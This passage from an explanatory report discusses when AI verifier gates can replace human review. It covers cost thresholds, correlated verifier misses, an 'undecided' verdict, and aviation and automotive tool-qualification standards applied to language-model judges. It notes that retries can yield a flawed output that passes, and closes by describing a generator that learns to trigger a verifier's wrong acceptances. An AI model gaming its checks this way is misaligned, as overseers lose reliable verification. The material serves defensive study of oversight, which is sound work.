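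For building plans, suppose a violation costs $50,000 to correct after construction and a review costs $200. Skipping review then saves money only if the residual flaw rate is below 0.4%, and showing this takes about 750 accepted plans with no violations. A small authority may not collect that many before the checker or the design software changes. When losses are much larger, sampling alone can't justify skipping review.

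The comparison should use the upper bound on *r*, not the best estimate, because a small sample with no flaws gives an estimate of zero. It should also treat each kind of output separately, because an average could hide that a gate is reliable enough for ordinary returns but not for returns of damaged goods.

The simple rule assumes that reviewers catch every flaw. If they catch only a share *d*, a review saves *drL*, so poor reviewers are less worth paying for. But the output is no safer without review. If its expected loss exceeds its value and review can't reduce that loss enough, it is better not to use it.

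The rule is also based only on the average loss. If a refund policy is encoded wrongly, thousands of customers can get the same wrong answer before anyone notices. An organisation that could not survive the combined loss needs a stricter limit than the formula gives.

### Two verifiers and a third verdict

As with the panel of judges, a second verifier helps only to the extent that it catches different flaws. If each misses 10% of flaws, both miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss exactly the same ones. In general, when each has a miss rate of *m* and their misses have a correlation of φ, the share that both miss is

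*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

Two verifiers that each miss 10% of faulty outputs would both miss about 4.5% if their errors were correlated at 0.391, the average among the nine judges. That correlation comes from a different task, so the figure is only an illustration. The manual review of GPT-4o's code gives a more direct example. The security scanners CodeQL and Semgrep missed the same 42% of vulnerable samples, compared with the 30% expected if their errors were independent.

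When two verifiers disagree, a gate that can only accept or reject an output risks doing either wrongly. A third verdict, "undecided", sends the case to a person. The table shows how this works for 1,000 outputs, 200 of them flawed. Each verifier misses 10% of flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones.

| Errors of the two verifiers | Both accept: flawed / sound | Undecided: flawed / sound | Both reject: flawed / sound | Flawed share of accepted outputs |
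|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 / 722 | 36 / 76 | 162 / 2 | 0.3% |
| Identical | 20 / 760 | 0 / 0 | 180 / 40 | 2.6% |

If two verifiers make independent errors, people review the 112 cases where the verifiers disagree, about a third of which are flawed, and few flaws get through. If the verifiers make identical errors, they never disagree, so people review nothing and ten times as many flaws get through. Two verifiers that often agree may therefore both be good, or they may miss the same flaws. Testing both on the same set of known flaws shows whether they miss the same ones.

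"Undecided" is also the right verdict when a building model lacks a property, a policy can be read two ways, or the verifier crashes. Amazon's policy gate and the ARCHER building checker already have verdicts for some of these cases. The third verdict loses its value if the gate uses it for most outputs, since people then have to review nearly everything. It also loses its value if the gate sends undecided outputs back to the model to try again, because the model may then produce a flawed version that passes.

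### How safety engineers qualify a checking tool

Engineers in aviation and car-making have long had to decide when a program may replace a human check. In aviation, the main software standard is DO-178C, and its companion, DO-330, covers the tools used to develop and check the software. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recognises the two documents as an acceptable route to approval.

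*Qualification* is the process of showing that a tool is dependable enough for a particular use. DO-330 has five qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool's level depends on what its errors could do and on how critical the aircraft software is. Software is level A if its failure could be catastrophic and level D if its failure would have minor effects.

| Use of the tool | Level A software | Level D software |
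|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-4 |
| It checks something, and its verdict also replaces a different check | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| It checks something, and its verdict replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The second row is stricter than the third for critical software because aviation relies on several successive checks. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains that using one tool's verdict to drop another check removes one of them. The same distinction applies to AI-written code. A scanner that replaces a manual search for unsafe database queries falls under the third row. If the team also stops reviewing access control because the scanner found nothing, the scanner falls under the second.

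The arrangement closest to an AI gate is an unqualified program that writes code, followed by a qualified checker, which Pothon (2015) discusses in *Dissimilar tools*. If the checker's verdict replaces only the check it performs, the checker needs TQL-5 and the code generator needs no qualification. But the checker earns credit only for the coding rules it tests, and people or other tools have to cover the rest. The developers must also avoid errors common to both programs, for example by using separate teams or different technical methods. Shared software libraries can defeat this, and Pothon doubts that two tools written in the same programming language are different enough. Two language models with much the same training data would have difficulty meeting this standard.

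ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, gives more weight to what happens after a tool makes a mistake. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials Ensuring Confidence in Your Software Tools* defines the standard's two ratings. *Tool impact* is TI1 if the tool's errors cannot introduce or hide a safety fault, and TI2 otherwise. *Tool error detection* is TD1 if there is high confidence that people or other tools will prevent or notice an error, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 needs no qualification. A TI2 tool needs qualification if it is rated TD2, and the most rigorous qualification if it is rated TD3.

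Adding a later check can therefore take less work than proving a tool reliable. In *ISO 26262*, Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed 37 tools that a company used to develop car software. Eleven would have needed qualification. After the company added some checks and restrictions, many as simple as inspecting a log file, only one did. The researchers' firm sells software for this kind of analysis, and the result doesn't measure how many errors got through.

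These ratings suit AI gates because the same verifier can need different levels of trust depending on where it is used. If a policy gate sends its answers straight to customers, nobody may notice a wrong acceptance until a customer complains, which suggests TD3. A building checker whose report goes to an official may rate TD1, but only if the official looks for violations independently instead of reading the report.

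### Verifiers that change with each update

Qualification applies to a particular tool in a particular setting. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-330 allows a qualified tool to be reused without further work only if the version, the requirements, the environment and the supporting data all stay the same. After a change, the user has to analyse what it affects and repeat the relevant checks. For a language-model judge, the environment would include the prompt, the settings and the software that turns evidence into text. A change in wording alone can alter the judge's verdicts, as the experiments with misleading formatters showed.

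Frequent updates are a problem even for conventional tools. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one formal verification tool, warns that every release that changes the tool's capabilities may need to be qualified again. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) raises the same problem for language models and notes that qualification is slow and expensive.

A model update is also harder to analyse than an ordinary software change. A programmer who changes the corridor rule can show that the rule for parking bays is untouched, but retraining a model can affect its verdicts on anything, so it isn't safe to retest only part of it. Users of a hosted model may not know that the provider has changed it. Anyone who relies on a model as a judge should therefore stay on one version where possible and repeat the full set of tests before adopting a new one.

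itemis' *Tool Qualification* lists four ways to qualify a tool under ISO 26262, and they suit language models unequally. Two depend on how the developer built the tool, either by assessing the process or by following a safety standard from the start. They offer little for a judge whose behaviour comes mostly from training. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) already expected machine-learning tools to be hard to qualify because of their complexity.

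The third method, testing the tool against its requirements, carries over best. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) used it for an existing verification tool and argued that a subset of possible test cases was enough. Testing only a subset is easier to justify for a program that applies the same rule to every input than for a judge that may treat two similar inputs differently. A judge needs a larger random sample and several runs of each case.

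The fourth method is a record of successful use. Pothon describes how an aviation team could first run a tool alongside its existing checks, record whether those checks find anything the tool missed, and use the record to argue for dropping the existing checks. An organisation could introduce an AI gate in the same way, with people reviewing every output at first. But the record covers one verifier and one generator, so it loses much of its value when either changes.

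Another option is to qualify something smaller and more stable than the model. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017), a project for NASA, studied this for a model checker, a complex program that searches a system's possible states for errors. The model checker would produce a proof of its result, and only the simpler program that checks the proof would need qualification. Lean's kernel serves as this simpler checker for AI-written mathematics. Where no proof is possible, a language model can write a checking program, as in ARCHER. Experts can test and freeze that program, so later updates to the model don't change it. This works only for requirements that someone can state precisely, so a model that judges whether a description fits an image would still need new tests after every update.

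Neither ISO 26262 rating accounts for a generator that adapts to the verifier. A compiler does not change its output to satisfy a test program, but a generator trained on the verifier's verdicts can learn to trigger wrong acceptances. The verifier's measured miss rate can therefore go out of date as the generator learns, even if the verifier never changes.
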